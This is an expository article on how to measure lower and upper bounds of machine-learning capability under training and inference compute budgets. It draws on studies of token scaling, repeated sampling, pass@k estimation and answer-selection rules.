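# Measuring upper and lower bounds on what machine-learning systems can do with limited computation

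## What it means to bound a system's capability at a given compute budget

How well a machine-learning system does at a task depends on how much computation it may use. A chess program usually plays better when it can search for a minute than when it can search for a second. Language models tend to solve more mathematics problems when they can write out more working before they answer. The limit on computation is called the compute budget, and people measure it in arithmetic operations, tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes), actions, time or money.

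A machine-learning system uses computation at two stages, training and inference. Training compute is the arithmetic used to create the model, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Inference compute is what the finished model uses on a task. For a given budget at either stage, a level of success that the system demonstrably reaches is a lower bound on its capability, and a level that it provably or arguably cannot exceed is an upper bound. Ordinary testing provides lower bounds, but upper bounds are much harder to establish because of how capability is defined.

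### Capability as the best that any protocol could get

A score depends on the model, the tasks and the protocol. The protocol is everything else about the test, such as the prompts, tools, number of attempts, feedback and stopping rule. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also includes the choice of test items in the protocol. The scaffold is the part of the protocol consisting of the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. Elicitation is getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, extra compute or further training.

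Minor details of a test protocol can affect a model's score more than the extra computation being tested. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five inexpensive models on 100 programming tasks. Under one protocol, a model wrote three programs and then picked one, with up to four times the token allowance of a single answer. The models scored 8.6 percentage points worse on average than when they answered once, mostly because the picking stage sometimes returned no usable choice. When the researchers replayed the same runs with a rule that kept the first available program in such cases, the models scored 3.6 points better than with a single answer, without using more tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model in the comparison, went from 93% to 99% on these tasks after the test machine was given a numerical library that its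 programs needed.

Yang and colleagues write the measured quantity as $A(\mathcal{M},\pi;D,I,E,H,B)$: the expected success rate of a model under protocol $\pi$, given the tasks, the information the model may see, the environment, the surrounding software and the budget. With the tasks and conditions held fixed, and the software counted as part of the protocol, this shortens to $A(M,\pi,B)$. Capability at a budget is then the largest value that any permitted protocol could reach:

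$$A^*(M,B)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_B}A(M,\pi,B)$$

Here $\Pi_B$ is the set of permitted protocols that use at most $B$ compute. The definition is meaningless unless it specifies what information and outside help are permitted, because a protocol that includes the answers in the prompt would score 100%, and one that forwards each task to a stronger model might too. Yang and colleagues use the same frozen model in every role and count every call toward the budget, including the calls in which the model judges its own answers. Of the eleven earlier studies in their survey, two counted such judging calls, five left them out, and four made none.

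$A^*$ never falls as the budget grows, because any protocol that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Measured scores can fall, as they did when the programming models above had four times the allowance. Those models could still have answered once, so their capability at the larger budget was at least their single-answer score.

*CreditAudit* (2026) defines capability as an average over a distribution of reasonable protocols, rather than a maximum, because real deployments vary their prompts and formats. The average is a sensible target when choosing a model for ordinary users, but the wrong one for bounding what a determined user could extract. It is still a lower bound if all the protocols are permitted and within the budget, because an average can't exceed the maximum.

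### Why one success is enough and many failures are not

For every permitted protocol that stays within the budget,

$$A(M,\pi,B)\le A^*(M,B).$$

A success therefore gives a lower bound on capability, because it shows that at least one protocol reaches that level. An upper bound must hold for every protocol in $\Pi_B$, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, it at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Treating the 5% as an upper bound would have been wrong by a factor of twenty,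 although the multiple attempts used more computation, so the rise to 100% reflects both a better protocol and a larger budget. Their argument applies to upper bounds based on observed behavior, not to mathematical proofs, which can rule out every protocol in a class at once.

Careful evaluators present their results as lower bounds. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual token budgets and still presented the results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. That seems right, and the claim should state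 the compute budget too. A score with no stated budget may well be a lower bound at some budget, but the reader cannot tell which.

Lower bounds can also be wrong. Suppose an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same hundred questions and reports the best score. That score is partly luck, and the winning prompt may do worse on new questions from the same source. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends tuning the protocol on part of the items, typically 70 to 80%, and computing the reported score on items not used for tuning. A score also overstates what a model has shown it can do if the model found the answers online. Barnett and Thiergart point out that even a lower bound without these errors holds only for tasks like those tested.

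### One model, a training budget, or an architecture

"The system" can mean three things, and a bound on one of them need not hold for the others.

The system can be a single model with frozen weights (the numbers set by training), in which case the quantity to bound is $A^*(M,B)$. Eliciting capabilities through further training changes the weights, so the model is no longer strictly fixed. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through training. An evaluator who trains the model further should state how much training the protocol allows, because the result then describes every model that the extra training could produce.

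The bound may instead apply to the best model that a training budget can produce. The maximum is then taken over all the models that $C$ operations of training could yield, as well as over protocols. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates something close to this, a performance boundary that rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of training compute. The boundary is a quantile of the scores of models that people have built, so a better training method could exceed it without contradicting the estimate.

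The claim may instead concern every system of a given architecture, regardless of its weights or training. Theorems usually take this form. For example, a proof that no transformer (the standard design for language models) of a certain size can do a task in a single pass applies to all such models, including those nobody will ever train.

A lower bound shown for one model also holds for its training budget and its architecture. If the model solves half the tasks, then its budget is enough to train a model that solves half the tasks, and its architecture can express one. An upper bound on an architecture applies to every model built on it, but it doesn't limit what the best use of a training budget could achieve unless the developer has to use that architecture. Similarly, an upper bound on a current model doesn't limit future models.

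### Tokens, operations, money and time

A compute budget needs a unit, and studies use different ones. The eleven earlier studies that Yang and colleagues survey measure it in samples, operations, tokens, model calls or dollars.

*LiveK12Bench* (2026) argues for measuring compute in tokens because each generated token takes one pass through the model and is billed as one unit. Models split text into tokens differently, but their token counts for identical inputs differed by less than 9%, while the amount they wrote differed roughly fivefold. The weakness of tokens is that a pass through a large model takes far more arithmetic than a pass through a small one. Counting operations accounts for this difference, but outsiders can rarely do it for commercial models whose size is secret. Parameter counts are a poor substitute. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) points out that sparse models can have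 an enormous number of parameters and still run as fast as an ordinary model, because they use only some of those parameters on each input.

Lowering the cost of running a model can increase the time it takes. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that a provider can serve a model more cheaply by serving it more slowly, so the same tokens may cost less and take longer. Prices can also change while the models stay the same. In the mathematics tests of Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with extra computation cost 17.6 cents a task at the peak rate and got fewer answers right than Claude Opus 5.5 did for 10.3 cents. At half the peak rate, DeepSeek was cheaper but still less accurate.

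These differences are large enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26 long engineering tasks and compared six of them at a range of time limits.

| Budget held equal | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|
| Tokens, as far as GPT-6 Astra's runs reach | GPT-6 Astra |
| Money, from about 33 cents to about 50 dollars an attempt | GPT-6.1 Sol |
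| Time, at the full limit of 4 to 18 hours | Claude Fable 5.2 |

At the full limit, Astra used 89 million tokens per attempt and Fable 211 million, yet Astra's attempts cost $235 and Fable's $105. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked models by efficiency, first using tokens and then elapsed time. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90 on one set of logic problems but 0.27 on a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

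A model may plan around the deadline it is given. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four for an aircraft design, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. So the score under an announced four-hour limit probably understates what Opus can do in four hours. An evaluator could instead announce an eight-hour limit and stop the run after four hours.

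Bounds in different units must be converted to a common unit before they can bracket a system's capability, and the conversions are rough. McFadyen and colleagues worked with published limits stated in tokens, turns and hours. For two benchmarks, they counted the tokens their own runs had used by the time they reached the published limit. A limit of 3.3 hours converted to about 7.3 million tokens, but a faster or terser model would have given a different figure.

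### "Lower bound" means the opposite in complexity theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they require, sets bounds on those resources. A lower bound means that no method can solve the problem with less than a certain amount of time or memory, so it is also an upper bound on the capability of any system with less than that amount. An algorithm that solves the problem in a given number of steps sets an upper bound on the steps required, and therefore a lower bound on what a system with that many steps can do.

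A limit on sorting can be stated as a minimum number of comparisons or as a maximum capability at a given budget. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders. Each comparison of two numbers has two possible outcomes, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most $2^{21}$, or 2,097,152, orders. A complexity theorist concludes that sorting ten numbers takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. By the same count, no method limited to 21 comparisons, including any not yet invented, can correctly sort more than 58% of the possible orders. A known method, merge insertion, never needs more than 22 comparisons, so at that budget the lower and upper bounds on capability meet at 100%.

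When evaluators adjust prompts over successive runs, the best performance they have found so far is a lower bound on $A^*$. The guidance from the government network confusingly calls this measuring the "upper bound" of a model's capability.

### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts 100 equally weighted tasks, and there is no sampling error. It solves 40 with a budget of 1 million tokens per task and 52 with 10 million. For 10 others, somebody has proved that the model cannot solve them within 10 million tokens per task under any permitted protocol.

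Capability at 10 million tokens then lies between 0.52 and 0.90. The gap consists of 38 tasks that the model failed but that no proof has ruled out. The model might solve some of them with a better scaffold, which would raise the lower bound, or a new proof might rule some out, which would reduce the upper bound. More failures under the same protocol would not change either bound.

At 1 million tokens, the range is 0.40 to 0.90. The upper bound of 0.90 carries over from 10 million tokens, since what is impossible with 10 million tokens is impossible with fewer. The 0.52 does not carry over, because reaching it may take more than 1 million tokens. On a capability curve, which plots measured success against budget, an upper bound at one point therefore also applies at every smaller budget, but a lower bound may not.

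The 0.90 ceiling also depends on what the proof rules out. If the ten tasks were four-option multiple-choice questions, and the theorem showed only that the model could do no better than guess, the model could still get 2.5 of them right on average, and the ceiling would be 0.925. A theorem about models without tools would give no ceiling for a protocol that lets the model run code.

Both bounds matter for the theory of bounded rationality, which asks how an agent with limited information and computing power should choose, or does choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted to replace the all-calculating agent of economics with this kind of limited agent. He warned that the approximations real organisms use "may not be the best" even at the level of computation they can handle. Finding one better method on the same budget is enough to refute the claim that an agent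 does as well as its computation allows. Confirming the claim requires an upper bound close to the agent's score.

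## Measuring performance as the inference budget grows

Every point on a measured capability curve is a lower bound on capability at that budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published several sets of these curves. For the set published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues measured twelve models on seven benchmarks, allowing between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run.

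### How to build a capability curve

The researchers did not test each budget separately. They gave the models one large token cap, then worked out from the records how the same runs would have scored under smaller caps:

1. Run the model five times on each task and score every answer it submits.
2. Give run $i$ the score of its best answer, $s_i$. On a pass-or-fail task this is 1 or 0.
3. Find $\kappa_i$, the number of tokens the run had used when it first earned that score.
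4. Credit the run with nothing before $\kappa_i$ and with $s_i$ from then on.
5. Average over all $N$ runs.

In symbols, where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise,

$$S_i(t)=s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),\qquad S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t).$$

Suppose a system attempts one task five times, with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. Three runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and two fail. The curve of success rate against token budget is at zero until 0.4 million, then jumps to 20%, to 40% at 2 million and to 60% at 6 million. When averaged over a hundred tasks, the curve looks smooth because each step is much smaller.

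To see whether a curve is still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues compute its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Dividing by $\log_{10}2$, about 0.301, turns the gain from one doubling into a rate per tenfold increase. In the example, success goes from 40% at 5 million tokens to 60% at 10 million, so $g$ is about 66 percentage points per tenfold increase. The researchers count a curve as flat if $g$ is below 1 point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

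Whether a curve counts as rising can depend on very few runs. A curve for one model on a 100-task benchmark averages 500 runs, but two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to make it count as rising. FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, had only 12 tasks in this study, so one late success gives a slope of 5.5 points. A single rising curve is therefore weak evidence of further gains, though ten out of ten rising curves would be hard to attribute to chance.

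On such a curve, the value at 1 million tokens comes from partway through a 10-million-token run, and an agent expecting 10 million tokens may leave an essential step until late. METR (2026) points out in a review of capability metrics that curves taken from within one run match curves from separate runs only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. In the aircraft-design result described earlier, announcing a longer deadline raised the score, which suggests that behavior sometimes does depend on those expectations. The value at 1 million tokens is still a lower bound, but probably a looser one than a run planned for 1 million tokens would give.

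### What larger budgets added

The study ran six models on the five main benchmarks: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. These models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, the study reused AISI's earlier results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

Because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary written by the model once the context passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it was prompted to refine the answer or try something different. In half the runs on the main benchmarks, it was told whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. A separate judge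 model stopped any run that submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The table compares success at the usual published budget with success at the study's cap, averaged over models and both kinds of run. The last column gives each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the budget increase.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
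|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

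The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, with a reported spread nearly as large as the average gain. Because TerminalBench's budget grew by only 37%, its results look at first like SWE-Bench Pro's, but its rate of improvement was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. HealthBench scores hardly changed although the budget grew 625-fold.

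A month later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The June gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points were measured from larger starting budgets. The usual limits run from 0.93 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from 0.47 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The June figures start at the top of each range and the July figure starts near the bottom, so most of the improvement came between those two starting points.

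For TerminalBench, the July baseline seems closer to ordinary practice, because 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI does not specify whether the 25% gain is relative or in percentage points. The models averaged about 66% on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so their average at 1 million would be roughly 53% if the gain is relative, or 41% if it is in percentage points.

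### Which answer gets the credit

These curves can't fall, because a run keeps its credit once it has submitted a correct answer, even if the model later finishes with a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, the model isn't told which of its answers was right, so a user would have to pick the right one from the list. Both kinds of run therefore measure a model together with something that can recognize a correct answer.

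McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission. Success fell on most benchmarks, and it fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report no loss on SWE-Bench Pro, where models settled on correct answers and kept them. This can only be true of the last submission, because the best submission beat the first by 12.7 points. In a small pilot, a language model choosing among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. Choosing well matters even more when models make many separate attempts, which the next section covers.

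Telling the model whether its answer is correct also changes the measurement, because the model can keep searching until an answer is marked correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

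Whether the feedback is realistic depends on the task. A programmer can run tests and a mathematician can use a proof checker, so scores with feedback may reflect the results they would get. Few people asking an open-ended expert question have anything comparable. For them, the 8.3-point gain beyond the usual budget without feedback is a better guide than the 15.5-point gain with it, and even that is a high estimate because it is based on the best submission.

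### When a curve goes flat

If a system's score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound on what the system can do. Even if the score levels off, it is often not the system's limit, because the evaluation protocol can cause the plateau.

On HealthBench, every run without feedback stopped because the model kept giving the same answer, and none used its full budget of 10 million tokens. The formula carries a stopped run's score forward unchanged, so the line stays flat all the way to 10 million. This shows that the models settled on answers early under these prompts, but it gives almost no evidence of what 10 million tokens of useful work on a medical question would achieve. Repetition also ended 92% to 98% of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, 34% of the runs without feedback used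 the whole budget, which fits with its curves still rising.

Agents also quit early without a judge stopping them. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr of METR describes a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to improve a language model, on which several models stopped after two to four hours on average. The post also discusses RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, where the score from a single attempt usually levels off but the best score keeps improving as the number of attempts grows. Agents on RE-Bench can typically see their scores as they work, so a simple program could run repeated attempts and keep the best, turning the flat curve into a rising one without changing the model.

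An evaluator can't safely conclude from a flat stretch in one run that the agent has stopped improving. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether forecasters, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could predict an AI research agent's progress from the first 5% to 20% of its budget. None did better than assuming that the score would stay where it was. Progress came in steps with long flat stretches between them, and the models predicted gains that didn't happen. Looking at several runs of the same task together did help show which tasks had the most room for improvement, so a group of runs may help an evaluator decide where to buy more tokens.

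People disagree about how common real plateaus are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period examined. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau on two long exercises, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Both can be right, since whether performance plateaus depends on the model, task and protocol. On one of those exercises, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest model stopped improving at a low score and the newest at a high one.

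Cost often decides where the measurement stops. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Measurement becomes expensive because it requires many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at first because tiny budgets rarely succeed, then falls, and eventually rises as tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A buyer can use the lowest point to see what a success costs, but that budget is too small for measuring capability, because the success rate can keep climbing after the cost per success starts to rise.

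### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can spend a fixed number of tokens on one long run or divide them among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by splitting each total budget into ten equal runs and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. At the full caps, ten runs beat one on average on all five main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
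|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

Short runs work when a model can answer a question straight away. A software task needs some exploration first, and a tenth of a small budget may be too little for that. The newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several runs, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten runs than with one.

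The HealthBench gain is less trustworthy than the others. Another language model marks the answers, and the differences between its marks and those of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they go in both directions. That would be true of an average, but this calculation uses the best of ten answers. An answer that deserves 0.2 would get a passing mark about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass about 92% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors cluster by question, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the 28-point gain.

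Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a neat way to tell when a long run has stopped being worth continuing. They used tasks with no known best solution, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, and compared solutions by Elo rating, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose one team makes $n$ independent attempts and another makes $m$, with no ties. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the $n+m$, so the first team has it with probability $n/(n+m)$. Its odds are $n$ to $m$, which gives it a lead of

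$$400\log_{10}(n/m)$$

Making ten times as many fresh attempts adds exactly 400 Elo points, whatever the task. An agent that gains more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens is benefiting from its earlier work. If it gains less than that, it would do better to start again.

Liu and colleagues ran four agents on fourteen problems, with five sessions per problem of up to 100 million tokens each. Several agents beat the 400-point rate early on, but all four had fallen below it on the combined results by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. So the agents' improvement was slowing at budgets where the same model could still do substantially better under a different protocol.

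The strongest human contestants on comparable programming-contest tasks improved faster as the days went on and eventually overtook the agents. Their results show that better solutions existed, but not that the models could have found them.

### What improves from one model generation to the next

A newer model's curve might be higher because the model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or uses fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. A task counts toward a model's reach if at least two independent runs solve it, so a single lucky success isn't enough. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens used per success.

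Reach grew on all six benchmarks analyzed. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance of solving a task of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved everywhere except HealthBench. Efficiency gains were more uneven. The newest models used about a third fewer tokens per success on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, but efficiency didn't clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath estimates rest on twelve tasks, so their exact size deserves little weight. In the July post, AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

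These gains make a small fixed budget increasingly misleading, because the test can end before a model finishes harder tasks that it could now complete. In the March study, models released from November 2025 onward kept improving at 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

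### Longer tasks need more tokens

The hardest tasks in these benchmarks tend to be the longest. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any tested agent used in a successful attempt. The relationship was a power law, $\text{tokens}\propto(\text{human time})^{b}$, with $b$ between about 0.7 and 1.0.

AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These examples grow faster than the fitted exponent implies, and the exponent is the better guide. Even with $b=1$, an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so a few thousand tokens becomes a few hundred thousand. The successes that used the fewest tokens give an upper bound on the number a task requires. AISI suggests that they reveal a minimum set by the work itself,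 but acknowledges that a later agent may need fewer.

If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget cuts them off first, and any measure based on task length will depend on the budget. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% at METR and often 80% at AISI. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the leading models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

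The 14-hour figure is weakly supported. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the longest task in the collection at 12 hours and only six tasks at eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap in that analysis because models succeeded too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. Just over a third of the task durations came from timing people, and experts estimated the rest.

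The budget also affects how fast progress appears. AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so horizons doubled in about five-eighths of the time. Anyone comparing two published doubling times should therefore check that the budgets match.

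None of this shows that extra thinking helps with a given task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objects that larger tasks take more work, for a person or a model. A hypothetical model might need exactly 1 million tokens for each hour of human work and solve every task that fits within its token budget. If its tasks ranged from 6 minutes to 100 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in budget would add a third of the tasks. The share of tasks solved would rise in a straight line against the logarithm of tokens, which is roughly the shape AISI reported in March. Yet tokens beyond the required amount would not help this model on any task.

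Greenblatt proposes measuring cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If the horizon doubles when the budget doubles, that fraction stays the same and the model is just doing bigger tasks. If the budget has to grow faster than the horizon, the model costs more per unit of work. The cybersecurity results show both bigger tasks and a higher cost per unit of work. AISI increased the token budget twentyfold and the horizon grew sevenfold, so the token allowance per hour of human work nearly tripled. In the Lyptus figures, the horizon grew 3.4-fold with five times the tokens, so the allowance per hour rose by about half.

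The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Greenblatt, pointed to METR data in which the horizon at first grows much faster than the budget, in some cases as about the fifth power of spending. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves come from cutting runs off early. An agent that completes an essential step just before its budget runs out will appear incapable at every smaller budget, and then appear to improve suddenly. The same problem probably affects AISI's horizons, which also come from cutting runs off at different token counts. If runs planned for 2.5 million tokens would have reached a horizon of more than 2 hours, the larger budget improved the horizon less than sevenfold, and more of the extra tokens went to working harder at tasks of the same length.

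## Repeated attempts: finding a right answer and choosing it

Language models choose each token partly at random, so a model that fails a problem once may solve it on another attempt. The ten-run scores in the previous section counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Researchers call this measure coverage, or pass@k for k attempts. High coverage means that the attempts at most tasks include a correct answer, but a person or program still has to identify it.

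### How coverage grows

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Coverage is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=1\%$, ten attempts reach 9.6%, a hundred reach about 63%, and five hundred reach 99%.

Problems differ in difficulty, so evaluators calculate coverage for each problem and then average the results. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models that both get half of their single attempts right. One has a 50% chance on every problem, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With ten attempts, the first model's coverage is 99.9% and the second's is still 50%, so the single-attempt score isn't enough to predict how much repetition will help.

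Real models fall somewhere in between. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early study of repeated sampling, tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on software issues from SWE-bench Lite. The model fixed 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. If every sample had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given issue, 250 samples would have fixed nearly all of them, so the model's chances on many issues must have been far lower. Across several tasks, the share of problems solved by at least one sample often rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples.

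An evaluator could measure pass@k by making $k$ attempts and checking whether any of them works, but the result would vary a lot from trial to trial. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives a steadier method. Draw $n$ samples, with $n\ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Putting the observed rate $c/n$ into the first formula instead underestimates coverage on average. With $p=1\%$, $n=200$ and $k=100$, the true coverage is 63%, but this simpler estimate averages about 55%, because one success fewer than expected lowers it more than one extra success raises it. Even the unbiased estimate is noisy here. Two successes in 200 samples give 75%,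 and one gives 50%.

### From a correct candidate to a correct submission

When the final answer must be one of the recorded candidates,

$$\text{final accuracy}=\text{coverage}\times\text{conversion}$$

where conversion is the chance of submitting a correct answer when at least one candidate is correct. Coverage is therefore a ceiling on what any selection rule can get from that pool. It is not an upper bound on the model's capability. More attempts might add correct answers to pools that had none, and a protocol that writes a fresh answer after reading the candidates isn't limited to the pool at all.

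The programming tests described earlier belong to a larger study called SELF-POT, in which Yang and colleagues gave the same five models 350 tasks from four domains. A single answer could use up to 131,072 output tokens in mathematics and programming, and 393,216 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The researchers compared it with three ways of using a larger allowance, again counting every call:

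- **Two attempts (twice the budget).** A majority vote picks the answer in mathematics. In programming, the rule picks the program that passes more of the public examples that come with the task.
- **Three attempts and a judge (four times the budget).** The same model reads its three answers and picks one.
- **Revision (four times the budget).** The model criticizes its answer and rewrites it if it finds a fault.

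An agent's actions change its environment, so on agent tasks the models compared plans instead of finished attempts, and revision meant reviewing progress every two turns. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, compared with giving a single answer.

| Domain | Tasks | Two attempts | Three and a judge | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | 100 | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
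| App workflows | 160 | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Terminal tasks | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

Only two of the models had room for revision, so the last column is the weakest evidence. We can learn little about voting from the mathematics result for two attempts. The first answer wins every tie, so a vote between two readable answers can't improve on the first.

In programming, the models found correct programs and then failed to submit them. Five models with 100 tasks each made 500 sets of three programs, and 457 of these sets contained a correct program. Besides the fallback rule described earlier, Yang and colleagues tried choosing from the same sets by the public examples:

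| Selection rule | Correct of 500 | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, as originally run | 376 | 82% |
| Model judge, keeping the first available program if it returns no usable choice | 437 | 96% |
| Program that passes the most public examples | 453 | 99% |

Single answers had solved 419 tasks. The public-example rule also cost 12% to 49% less because it needs no judging call. Besides avoiding empty submissions, it was better at picking correct programs. Of the 98 sets that held both right and wrong programs, it chose correctly in 94, compared with 78 for the judge with a fallback. The candidates were identical, so the whole difference comes from the selection rule. However, the researchers applied the alternative rules after the fact, so the exact gains need to be confirmed on new tasks.

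Mathematics problems come without public tests, and choosing a correct answer from several attempts is harder there. Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer for 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a correct one for only 30, one fewer than it got right with single answers. In the other eight, the judge picked a wrong answer. Over all the mathematics pools, the judge with a fallback got 186 right and a three-way vote got 182, a difference that chance could explain. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

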